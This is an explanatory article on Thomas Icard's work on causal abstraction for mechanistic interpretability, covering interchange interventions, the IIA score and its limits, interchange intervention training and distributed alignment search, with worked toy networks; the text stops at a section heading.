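# Thomas Icard on causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability

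## Who Thomas Icard is, and what it means for an algorithm to describe a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a system is a true account of how the system works. In AI research, the system is usually a neural network, a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of arithmetic, and the description is an algorithm short enough to write on one page. To test the description, researchers change something inside the algorithm, make the matching change inside the network, and check whether both changes have the same effect. The theory matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks.

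Thomas Icard is a philosopher at Stanford University. He developed the theory of causal abstraction for neural networks with Atticus Geiger, the linguist Christopher Potts and others. Geiger, the first author of all the main papers, did his Ph.D. at Stanford, where Icard was one of his advisers.

### Icard's work

Icard is the Clarence Irving Lewis Professor of Philosophy and holds a courtesy professorship in computer science, according to his Stanford University faculty profile, *Thomas Icard*. He also directs the university's Suppes Center for Logic and Philosophy of Science, according to Stanford Law School's *Thomas Icard*, and earlier held fellowships at Carnegie Mellon and Caltech. Much of his research is on subjects other than neural networks, including mathematical logic, formal systems for reasoning about causes, and how ordinary people judge causes. With Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua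 Knobe, he proposed a measure of how strongly people judge that an event caused an outcome, given how normal the event was. The measure predicted a new effect, which appeared in two studies. A book on rational thinking with limited mental resources, *Resource Rationality*, is forthcoming from MIT Press.

ML Anthology's *Icard, Thomas*, an index of machine-learning papers, has most of the work on networks, which went roughly like this:

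- **2021.** Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts applied causal abstraction to trained networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.
- **2022.** Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Lu, Josh Rozner, Elisa Kreiss, Icard, Noah Goodman and Potts turned the test into a way of training networks, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*.
- **2023.** Geiger, Wu, Potts, Icard and Goodman automated the search for an algorithm's variables inside a network, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The conference version followed in 2024.
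- **2025.** Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory, more than two years after they first submitted it to the journal. The other authors are Amir Zur, Maheep Chaudhary, Sonakshi Chauhan, Jing Huang, Aryaman Arora, Wu, Goodman, Potts and Icard.
- **2025.** Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, took the theory back to philosophy, as an account of what it is for a brain or a machine to carry out a computation.

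Icard's more recent work on networks is quite hands-on. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), by Hu, Ward and colleagues including Icard and Potts, compares a mathematical language model with a version of it that was trained further to reason at length before answering. The researchers fitted a small add-on to each layer of the original model to reproduce what the extra training had changed there. Each add-on splits into separate features, few of which are active at any moment. Only about 8% of the features were directly related to reasoning, and 2.4% of the features were responsible for the habit of writing words like "wait". When the researchers removed that 2.4% from the add-ons, answers shrank by more than half, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks. This isn't a causal abstraction study in the strict sense, because nobody specified an algorithm in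 advance, but the decisive evidence again comes from changing something inside a model.

In spring 2026 Icard, Geiger, Zur and Huang taught a new course on mechanistic interpretability at Stanford University, with a session on the theory of causal abstraction. More than 200 students applied, far more than the teachers had expected. Geiger now works at Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to understand and design AI systems. Icard is also spending 2026–27 at Goodfire, "working full-time on the science of interpretability", as he writes on his Stanford page.

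He has touched on AI safety in public at least once. In *What does it mean to implement an algorithm*, an April talk at the University of Texas at Austin, Icard (2026) asked what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to run an algorithm. The AI+Human Objectives Initiative, a group of researchers concerned with the safety and social impact of AI, hosted the talk. In his abstract, Icard promises to discuss "possible implications for AI interpretability and safety" but does not say what they are. It would be a stretch to infer a view about the dangers of AI from that.

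### Knowing everything and understanding nothing

The theory starts from the fact that researchers already have, in one sense, all the causal facts about a neural network, as Geiger and colleagues point out. Anyone who has the file can list every weight (a number fixed by training) and every activation (the number a unit takes on for a given input), and can compute what would happen if any of these were different. But a few billion multiplications are not an explanation that a person can use.

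By contrast, it is often easy to invent a simple algorithm for the same task. It is harder to tell whether that algorithm faithfully describes this particular network or is what Geiger and colleagues call a "just-so" story, which sounds right but has no connection to what happens inside the network. Correct answers alone can't settle this, because very different procedures can give the same answers.

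Cognitive science has faced this problem for decades. Researchers can study a mind's brain chemistry, or only its inputs and outputs. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr argued for a level between these, the algorithmic level, which describes the steps that lead from input to output. In *Causal Abstraction and Computational Explanation*, a lecture at the University of Pittsburgh, Icard (2024) observed that people rarely make this talk of levels precise, and offered causal abstraction as a way to do it.

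Neural networks are a good place to try, because researchers can record any neuron and alter it at will. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a brain science with the same access, and note that many philosophers have thought even this would leave us far from understanding thought. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, compared a network to a hurricane or a brain. In each, a great many small quantities act on one another, and understanding means grouping them into a few large ones without getting the causes wrong. Nobody can set the air pressure at a chosen point in a hurricane and run the storm again, but the equivalent change to a network takes a line of code. Researchers can therefore test claims about a network's inner workings in a way they mostly can't test claims about the weather.

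### Causal models and what it takes for one to abstract another

The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, their possible values, and a rule for each variable, called its mechanism, that determines its value from the values of the others.

Geiger, Harding and Icard take their example from psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both are matching pairs or both are mismatched. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. It is "no" for two diamonds and a smile with a frown. The task requires judging a relation between relations, and psychologists have used it to study abstract thought in infants and animals. Humans can do it, and so can chimpanzees with some help from symbols, but pigeons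 and other primates have not shown that they can.

An obvious algorithm has seven variables. Four inputs, A1 to A4, are each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1, for "yes", if B1 equals B2.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. If we hold B2 at 1, it stays at 1 whatever A3 and A4 are, and C still responds to B2 as before. Feeding the model an input is also a hard intervention, which sets the values of A1 through A4.

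The network is the low-level model L, and the algorithm is the high-level model H. Comparing them requires an alignment, a term that here has nothing to do with giving AI human values. An alignment assigns to each variable of the algorithm a group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a map that turns the values in the group into a value of the algorithm's variable. Network variables outside every group are not part of the description.

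These maps do two jobs. They translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm; call this translation τ. They also translate a hard intervention i on whole groups in the network into a hard intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, under that alignment, if for every intervention i that the maps cover

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

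where "Run" means letting the model compute all its values. In words: intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, and you get what you would have got by translating the intervention first and running the algorithm. With no intervention beyond the choice of input, this only requires that the two models go through matching states. The force of the definition is in the other cases, where the network ends up in combinations of states that no input would produce.

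This condition predates Geiger and Icard's group. The idea of grouping small variables into large ones goes back at least to Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues gave the equation in 2017, under the name "exact transformation", as a test of whether two causal models can describe the same situation. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern added the requirement that each high-level variable have its own cluster of low-level ones, which makes an abstraction "constructive", and showed that some exact transformations fail it. This earlier work dealt with probabilistic models of systems in general. Geiger and colleagues dropped the probabilities because a network's arithmetic has none. They also relaxed Beckers and Halpern's condition that the maps cover every possible value of a group, and the example below shows why that helps.

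### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote out a small network that does the pairs task. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and replaces a negative total with zero.

The first hidden layer computes x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with negatives cut to zero. The first two units are both 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. Their sum, a, is therefore 0 for "same" and 1 for "different", and the sum of the other two units, b, does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes a − b, b − a, a and b, again with negatives cut to zero. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the last two, giving |a − b| − 0.99(a + b), or zero if that is negative. An output of 0 counts as "yes" and anything above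 0 as "no".

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Total before the cut | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

(The paper prints the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. This has to be a slip: with plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and so the wrong answer. The formula for a larger version of the network, in the general theory paper, has the minus signs.)

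The natural alignment pairs each input of the algorithm with the matching input of the network, and C with the output unit. It pairs B1 with the first two hidden units, and B1's map gives 1 if their values are equal and 0 otherwise. It pairs B2 with the next two in the same way. The alignment leaves out the second hidden layer.

For the input (1,1,1,0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the algorithm answers "no". The network's first hidden layer is (0,0,1,0) and its output is 0.01, which also means "no". If we keep the same input and set the first two hidden units to (1,0), they are unequal, so the matching intervention on the algorithm sets B1 to 0. B1 and B2 are then both 0, and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". In the network, a and b are now both 1 and the output is 0, so its answer also changes to "yes".

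One success like this proves little, but the full check is short in a network this small. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on the values of a and b, not on whether those values came from the input or from an intervention, so the four rows of the table cover both cases.

Suppose someone sets the first two hidden units to (1,1). They are equal, so the map would give "same", but a is now 2, and if the second pair matches, the network outputs 0.02, a "no" where the algorithm's answer is "yes". No input produces (1,1), since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. A partial map can therefore leave that value out, and the abstraction holds for the values that do occur. This restriction seems reasonable, though it means the algorithm describes the network only within its normal range.

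The example also shows how a just-so story fails. A rival algorithm could compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, then check whether the two results agree. With zeros and ones, both algorithms amount to checking whether the number of ones is even, so both give the right answer on all sixteen inputs, and no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart. But every hidden unit in the network is 0 on both (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1), although A1 and A3 differ in the first case and match in the second. No group of hidden units carries the result of comparing A1 with A3, so with the inputs lined up one to one, the rival is not a constructive abstraction of this network.

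Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment breaks down into three steps: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging values that make no difference. When the correct algorithm is aligned with the hand-built network, the last step merges (1,0) and (0,1) into one value, "different", and discards which input was larger. They connect this step to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A good explanation cites the cause at the level of detail that matters for the effect, so if a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

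This was easy because Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights to suit the algorithm. Nobody chooses a trained network's weights that way, so researchers have to propose both an algorithm and an alignment, then test how well they fit the network.

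## Testing and training networks by swapping internal states

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) set out a three-step procedure for trained networks. The researcher proposes an algorithm, searches for locations in the network that might hold the algorithm's variables, and tests each candidate alignment with interchange interventions, which swap internal states between two runs.

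An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations at a chosen location. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the activations at that location with the recorded ones, and the later layers compute the output from there. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output to compare with the network's. The researcher can set a value without knowing how the network encodes it, by copying the activations from an input that produces that value.

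Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third. On the base input (1,2,3), the algorithm's first sum is 3 and its answer is 6. On the source input (4,5,6), the first sum is 9. If we run the algorithm on the base but take the first sum from the source, the answer is 9 + 3 = 12. So if some location in the network holds the first sum, copying its activations from the source run into the base run must also give 12. If that location instead held the total of all three numbers, and the network output that total unchanged, the swap would give 15. The hypothesis holds if every pair of inputs gives the predicted answer.

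### Why reading information out is not enough

In 2021 the more common tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some variable from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that variable. Geiger and colleagues argue that the probe's success can't show that the network uses this information, and they prove it with a tiny network of their own.

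The network has three hidden units. For inputs x, y and z, the first computes x + y, the second x + y + z, and the third z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two, so the first unit's sum has no effect on it. On (1,2,3) the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and if we replace the first unit's 3 with the 9 from (4,5,6), the output is still 6. A probe on the first unit will nevertheless find x + y with perfect accuracy, which could be mistaken for good evidence that the network follows the two-step algorithm.

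### The 2021 test on a language model

The main experiment used Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI), in which the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All the sentences follow one template, with slots for quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some", "no"), adjectives, an adverb and a negation. For example, "every silly professor sells not every book" neither entails nor contradicts "every silly professor sells not every chair", so that pair is neutral. The vocabulary is simple, but the quantifiers and negations interact in complicated ways. The researchers used the hardest split of the data, where the training set contains only just enough information to work out the rest.

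| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM, an older general-purpose design | 46.3% |
| Tree network built specially for the task | 80.2% |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 88.5% |

BERT was the first general-purpose model to do well on this split. The question was whether it did so by following something like the algorithm that had labeled the data. That algorithm comes from natural logic, a way of reasoning directly on sentences, which Icard had earlier written about with Lawrence Moss. The algorithm lines up the two sentences word by word, works out how each pair of words is related, and combines these relations into relations between phrases until it reaches the whole sentences. "Stale bread" is narrower than "bread", so "some baker eats some stale bread" entails "some baker eats some bread". If we swap in the opposite relation from another example, where the first phrase is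 the broader one, the algorithm's answer changes to neutral.

The algorithm has 14 intermediate variables, one for each pair of matching words or phrases. Geiger and colleagues tested them one at a time, each with a simplified algorithm that computes a single relation and uses it to reach the answer. They took 1,000 examples that the network got right and tried all one million ordered pairs of them as base and source, at many locations in the network. Since they didn't expect a perfect match, they looked for the largest group of examples where every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

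For almost all of the 14 variables, they found a location in BERT where the match held on a sizable group of examples. In the BiLSTM, these groups were much smaller. For the relation between the two object phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence. Probes found the same relation in nearly every location tried, while swaps worked in only a few.

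However, the match held on only part of the sample, and on a different part for each variable, so nobody showed that BERT ran the whole algorithm on even one group of examples. A group could also qualify with only one swap that should have changed the answer. The rest could be swaps that should change nothing, which would pass even at a location the network ignores. The training data also included labeled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences, and without those pairs BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. Finding phrase relations inside a network is less surprising when it was trained on them. I read the study as good evidence that BERT computed many of these relations and used them some of the time.

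### One number for the match, and a network that fails

Finding the largest consistent group is laborious, and later work mostly uses a simpler score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Write Swap(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on base b when the variable V has the value it takes on source s. Then for an algorithm H, a network N and the group of units π(V) aligned with V,

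IIA = the share of pairs (b, s) for which Swap(H, b, s, V) = Swap(N, b, s, π(V)).

With a large input space, researchers estimate this from a random sample of pairs.

The paper's smallest example is a network that computes "and". Each of its two inputs is 1 for true or 0 for false. The first hidden unit is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second. The second hidden unit is 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

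| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network gets all four answers right. The natural algorithm has one variable that stores the first input, another that stores the second, and an output that is true if both are. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), swapping the first variable makes both variables true in the algorithm, so its answer is "true". In the network, the first unit is 0.45, from the source, and the second is 0.50, from the base. The result is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false".

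The failure comes from the small weights of 0.05. When both inputs are true, each unit gets a little extra from the other unit's input, and the network needs that extra to get above zero. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, there are 32 swaps. For each variable, four swaps should give "true", but three of them fail. The IIA is therefore 81.25%, with 6 failures out of 32, even though the network gives the right answer for every input.

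### Training a network to match

The 2022 paper's main idea was to use these failures as training signals. In interchange intervention training (IIT), the network's target after a swap is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss(Swap(H, b, s, V), Swap(N, b, s, π(V))),

where Loss is any standard measure of the distance between the network's raw scores and the target. The correction flows back through both runs, so the weights below the swapped location get two updates, one from the base and one from the source. Researchers can add this loss to the ordinary one for right answers.

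In the "and" network, one update on a failing swap is enough to make all 32 swaps agree with the algorithm, so IIA is 100%. The update raises the main weights from 0.45 to 0.5012 and from 0.5 to 0.5512, and slightly changes the output weights and the number subtracted. The swap that gave −0.05 now gives about 0.13, so the answer is "true".

A loss of zero guarantees that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under this alignment, provided each term is zero only when the two outputs match. No term can be negative, so if the sum is zero, every term is zero and every swap matches, as abstraction requires. The converse fails because the loss depends on raw scores, while abstraction here requires only the same final answer. The repaired network gets "true" with a score of 0.13, which is positive and therefore correct, but still leaves some loss. Real training never reaches zero loss,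 so it helps that abstraction doesn't require it. The guarantee also covers only the pairs in the sum, so it matters how the training carries over to new inputs.

### Three experiments from 2022

Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two other ways to put the same knowledge into a network. Multi-task training turns probing into a training method. It adds small classifiers that predict the values of the algorithm's variables from the aligned locations, and adjusts the network to make those predictions more accurate. Data augmentation makes new examples by cutting and pasting parts of inputs, and uses the algorithm to label them.

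In the first task, MNIST-PVR, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The training data leave out certain digits in each of those three positions, and the test uses the omitted digits there. In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network reads a command and a small grid world and must produce the actions that reach the right object. Its tests cover combinations of color and shape, combinations of size and shape, directions, and action sequences longer than any in training. All scores below are percentages, measured on new kinds of input.

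| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: IIA | New color | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 20.6 | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Multi-task | 0.0 | 20.5 | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | – | – | – |
| IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0 | 96.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

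Most of the jump from 0 to 93.9% on the digits depends on one extra piece of knowledge, that states can be swapped between positions. For example, IIT can copy the state for a top-right digit into the bottom-left slot, which gives the network practice with digits in places where the training images never have them. Without these cross-position swaps, test accuracy was 0.09%. Data augmentation, which moves the images themselves around, got within three points of IIT. On ReaSCAN, IIT alone was slightly worse than multi-task training for new colors, and new directions stayed hard for every method. Combining IIT with multi-task training gave the best results throughout.

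The third experiment used MQNLI and BERT again, with a single variable for the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. When the researchers aligned this variable with layer 6 or later, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA to nearly 100%. Data augmentation also gave perfect accuracy, but very low IIA. I find this the most telling of the three results because the two methods produced networks that answered equally well but were very different internally.

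### Later uses of IIT

Other researchers soon applied the method, and Esponera and Cinà (2025) list several examples in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. One group used IIT to train smaller copies of BERT, and another used it to teach models about the letters inside the chunks of text they process. A third used it to build networks with known internal circuits, which serve as test cases for interpretability methods. This may be the most natural use, since the algorithm is correct by design.

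Esponera and Cinà tried a harder task, predicting the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes after breakfast. They took the algorithm from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted, and gave the network one module for each of the algorithm's 13 variables. Everything was simulated, including the 30 test patients. IIT lowered the average error at all four prediction times, from 30 minutes to two hours, though the results overlapped and the sample was too small for a significance test. To get this result, they had to remove feedback loops from the simulator, and these loops matter in a real body. With the loops put back, IIT didn't consistently improve any of the four network designs they tried. They also warn that IIT will train a wrong algorithm into a network as readily as a right one.

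*CAuSE* (2025) applies the IIT loss to natural-language explanations of classifiers that take several kinds of input. Its version of the loss is the gap between two models' output probabilities after matched swaps, and is meant to keep the explanations faithful to the classifier.

### How far to trust the score

IIA has become the usual measure of success in this line of work, and in 2026 several groups examined what it measures. Its most basic limit is that it compares only final outputs after a swap. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, the score ignores the algorithm's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Two algorithms that differ internally but give the same outputs after the tested swaps will therefore get the same score.

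In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in practice. They compared more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct high-level description is known, from a simulated gas to a computer chip. They also paired a valid explanation with a subtly broken one in six cases, and IIA distinguished the two in only two of them. In one of the cases it missed, the error arose through a variable that the explanation left out, and IIA never intervenes on such variables. They conclude that even a perfect IIA score doesn't certify an abstraction, since variables between input and output may still not match.

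Their replacement, the Causal Abstraction Error, intervenes on several variables at once and disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. It caught all six failures, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. But it requires a complete mapping between the system's states and the algorithm's values, which the researchers had because they wrote the alignments by hand. For a trained network, people are usually still trying to find that mapping. The new measure also takes the alignment as given, so, like IIA, it can give a good score to an alignment contrived to pass.

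Another problem is that an average doesn't show which inputs an explanation works for. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), with Icard and Geiger as senior authors, Li, Tan and colleagues returned to the 2021 idea of consistent groups. They trained a small language model to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps worked, the main group contained mostly inputs where "A and B" was false. For those inputs the answer is simply C, so a location that holds only C can look like one that holds the answer. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and could distinguish it from an equivalent one, "(A or C) and (B or C)".

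They had a similar result with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model that had to recall who did what in a list of ten items. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were consistent with this hypothesis, which worked well for items near the start and end of the list and badly for those in the middle. Their third case shows a risk of the method. A location in Llama-3.1-8B that should have held a city's language had an IIA of just 14.3%, against about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. But swapping English for English should change nothing, so a location with no information about language would also score well on those pairs.

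The score also depends on which swaps the researchers try. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a layer of a digit-reading network from 512 units to 256 and compared the smaller version with the original. When each unit had a 10% chance of being part of a swap, the best method scored 99.0%. The same method scored 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both scores are correct, so an IIA is hard to interpret without knowing how the swaps were drawn.

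The measured score also has sampling error. For n random swaps, a standard bound puts the true score within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 1,000 swaps give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400 swaps. The bound assumes that researchers fix n in advance, but they often check the results as they come in and stop when they like them. Asiaee proposes intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. The version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 64 runs to establish a score of at least 90%, while the cruder one needed 1,141. These intervals make IIA a more reliable estimate, but they don't show whether the algorithm is the right one.

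Random swaps may also be an inefficient way to choose between rival explanations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree, then discards the candidates that predict the wrong result. When no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates, the method certifies that they all agree with the network, which must be true if the original list included the correct explanation. In tests on images of colored digits, this took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, none of the candidates was correct, and the method could issue an invalid certificate with no sign of error. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these invalid certificates.

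## Extending the theory to features spread across neurons

The tests so far swap whole neurons, and the definition behind them gives each variable of the algorithm its own separate group of neurons. But in trained networks, one concept often involves many neurons, and one neuron often takes part in several concepts. Cognitive scientists such as Paul Smolensky pointed this out in the 1980s, and interpretability researchers now call neurons that take part in several concepts polysemantic. If two concepts share the same neurons, swapping all of those neurons changes both concepts, and swapping only some partly changes each. In their 2025 general theory, Geiger and colleagues therefore let a variable of the algorithm correspond to a pattern across neurons, such as a direction in the space of a layer's activations.

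### A network tilted by 20 degrees

Their smallest example is a network that computes "and". Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

y1 = x1 cos 20° + x2 sin 20°

y2 = −x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The output is True if 1.28 × y1 + 0.60 × y2 equals 2, and False otherwise. These weights, rounded here to two decimals, undo the rotation, so the sum always equals x1 + x2 and the network gets all four inputs right.

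The algorithm is the same as for the earlier "and" network, with one variable for each input. Suppose the network stores the first input in y1. We can test this with the base (0,1) and the source (1,1).

| Run | y1 | y2 | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0,1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.00 | False |
| Source (1,1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | True |
| Base, with y1 from the source | 1.28 | 0.94 | 2.20 | False |
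| Base, with the first unrotated coordinate from the source | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | True |

In the algorithm, this swap makes both variables true, so the answer should be True. Swapping y1 gives 2.20 and the wrong answer. But if we first rotate the two units back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is x1. Swapping that coordinate and rotating again gives 2 and the right answer.

Some swaps of y1 would still fail if the strict output rule were relaxed so that the network answered True for any sum above a cut-off, wherever that cut-off was set. With source (1,1) and base (0,0), the answer should be False, but the sum is 1.64. With source (1,0) and base (1,1), the answer should be True, but the sum is only 1.56. The network does follow the algorithm, but the algorithm's variables don't each correspond to a single neuron.

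### Interventions that build on the old mechanism

The successful swap sets one tilted coordinate and leaves the other at the value the base input gave it, so the final values of y1 and y2 depend on the base. With base (0,1) they are 1.28 and 0.60, but with base (0,0) they are 0.94 and −0.34. The swap is therefore not a hard intervention on the hidden units, so Geiger and colleagues define a broader operation, the interventional, which takes the old mechanisms of some variables and returns new ones. A hard intervention is the special case that ignores the old mechanism and returns a constant.

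On its own this is far too broad, since it allows any change to a model that keeps the same variables. The useful interventionals are those that act on separable parts, as hard interventions do. Write a∘b for "first a, then b". Hard interventions on single variables obey two laws:

- If a and b have different targets, a∘b = b∘a, so the order is irrelevant.
- If a and b have the same target, a∘b = b, so the later one wins.

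An intervention algebra is a set of interventionals that combine exactly as hard interventions on some set of variables do. One example is the set of operations that each set one digit of a number and leave the others alone. Setting the tens digit of 583 to 4 gives 543, which depends on the old value, so this is not a hard intervention on the number. But the digits behave like separate variables, because the tens and units digits can be set in either order with the same result, and a later setting of a digit overrides an earlier one. By contrast, flipping a bit breaks the rule that the later operation overrides the earlier one, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

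To reach such parts, researchers re-describe the network in new variables. A bijective translation is a re-description τ that loses nothing, so that every state in the old variables matches exactly one state in the new ones. If F gives the old mechanisms, the new ones are

F\*(v\*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v\*))),

which means: translate the state back, apply the old mechanisms, and translate the result forward. Rotating a layer's activations is one such translation. A hard intervention on a new variable then corresponds to an interventional on the old ones, which translates, fixes the value and translates back. Geiger and colleagues prove that these interventionals always form an intervention algebra, and that the old and new descriptions agree under all of them.

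They therefore define a modular feature as any set of variables that forms an intervention algebra and is accessible through a bijective translation. The definition of constructive abstraction stays the same, because researchers can translate the network first and then apply the old test to the result.

### Why the theory doesn't assume straight lines

Many interpretability researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store concepts as directions or as subspaces spanned by several directions. If it is right, rotations are the only translations needed. Geiger and colleagues don't build the hypothesis into the theory because it might rule out real structure. They cite the "onion" representations that Róbert Csordás and others found in simple recurrent networks, which linear methods can't identify. They think experiments should settle whether a given set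 of features is useful. This is reasonable for a general theory, but it puts few limits on the choice of translation, and the next section discusses the consequences.

The general theory also replaces the yes-or-no question of abstraction with a matter of degree. Approximate abstraction is a score of the form

S over I drawn from P of Sim(τ(Run(L with I)), Run(H with ω(I))).

Sim compares the translated state of the network with the state of the algorithm, P determines how often each intervention I is used, and S is a statistic such as the average. IIA is the case where Sim is 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and S is the average.

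The choice of statistic can matter a lot. One of the paper's examples in effect compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. They differ by 10 whenever there is a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5 but the worst is 10. Geiger and colleagues remark that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input, while faithfulness matters less for others. An average is the wrong statistic for the first kind, because average faithfulness can be high even when the account fails badly on a few inputs.

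### Learning the rotation

In the tilted network we knew the rotation. For a trained network, someone has to find it, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the trained network, and how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables gets. Freeze the network's weights.
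2. Start with some rotation R of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations with R.
4. Copy the dimensions assigned to the variable from source to base, rotate back with R⁻¹, and let the later layers compute an output.
5. Compare this output with the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, adjust R to reduce the difference, and repeat with new pairs.

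With one variable V and its assigned dimensions Y, the loss is

Σ over pairs (b, s) of CE(RotatedSwap(N, R, b, s, Y), Swap(H, b, s, V)),

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the right answer. With several variables, each can have its own source. This is nearly the loss of interchange intervention training, but here the network stays fixed and only the description of it changes.

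The first test used a small network trained on the pairs task from psychology. When the first hidden layer had 16 units, DAS found both "same or different" variables with an IIA of 100%. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. A second rotation, trained to find the identity of the first object inside the "same or different" variable, did no better than chance, so the network seems to have stored the relation itself, not the objects. These scores are the best of three attempts and come from the training data.

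A language task showed why the second rotation is useful. DAS found a perfect match between a fine-tuned BERT and an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But this time the second rotation split the variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. BERT had stored the pair of words in that subspace, although the perfect IIA alone would have suggested that it had stored the relation between them.

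Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on random, untrained networks that solved the task no better than chance. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They interpreted the experiment as a check that DAS can't build new behavior out of random structure, but the rise in IIA is also a reason for caution, because a large enough layer gives DAS many directions to search over.

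### From Alpaca to Llama

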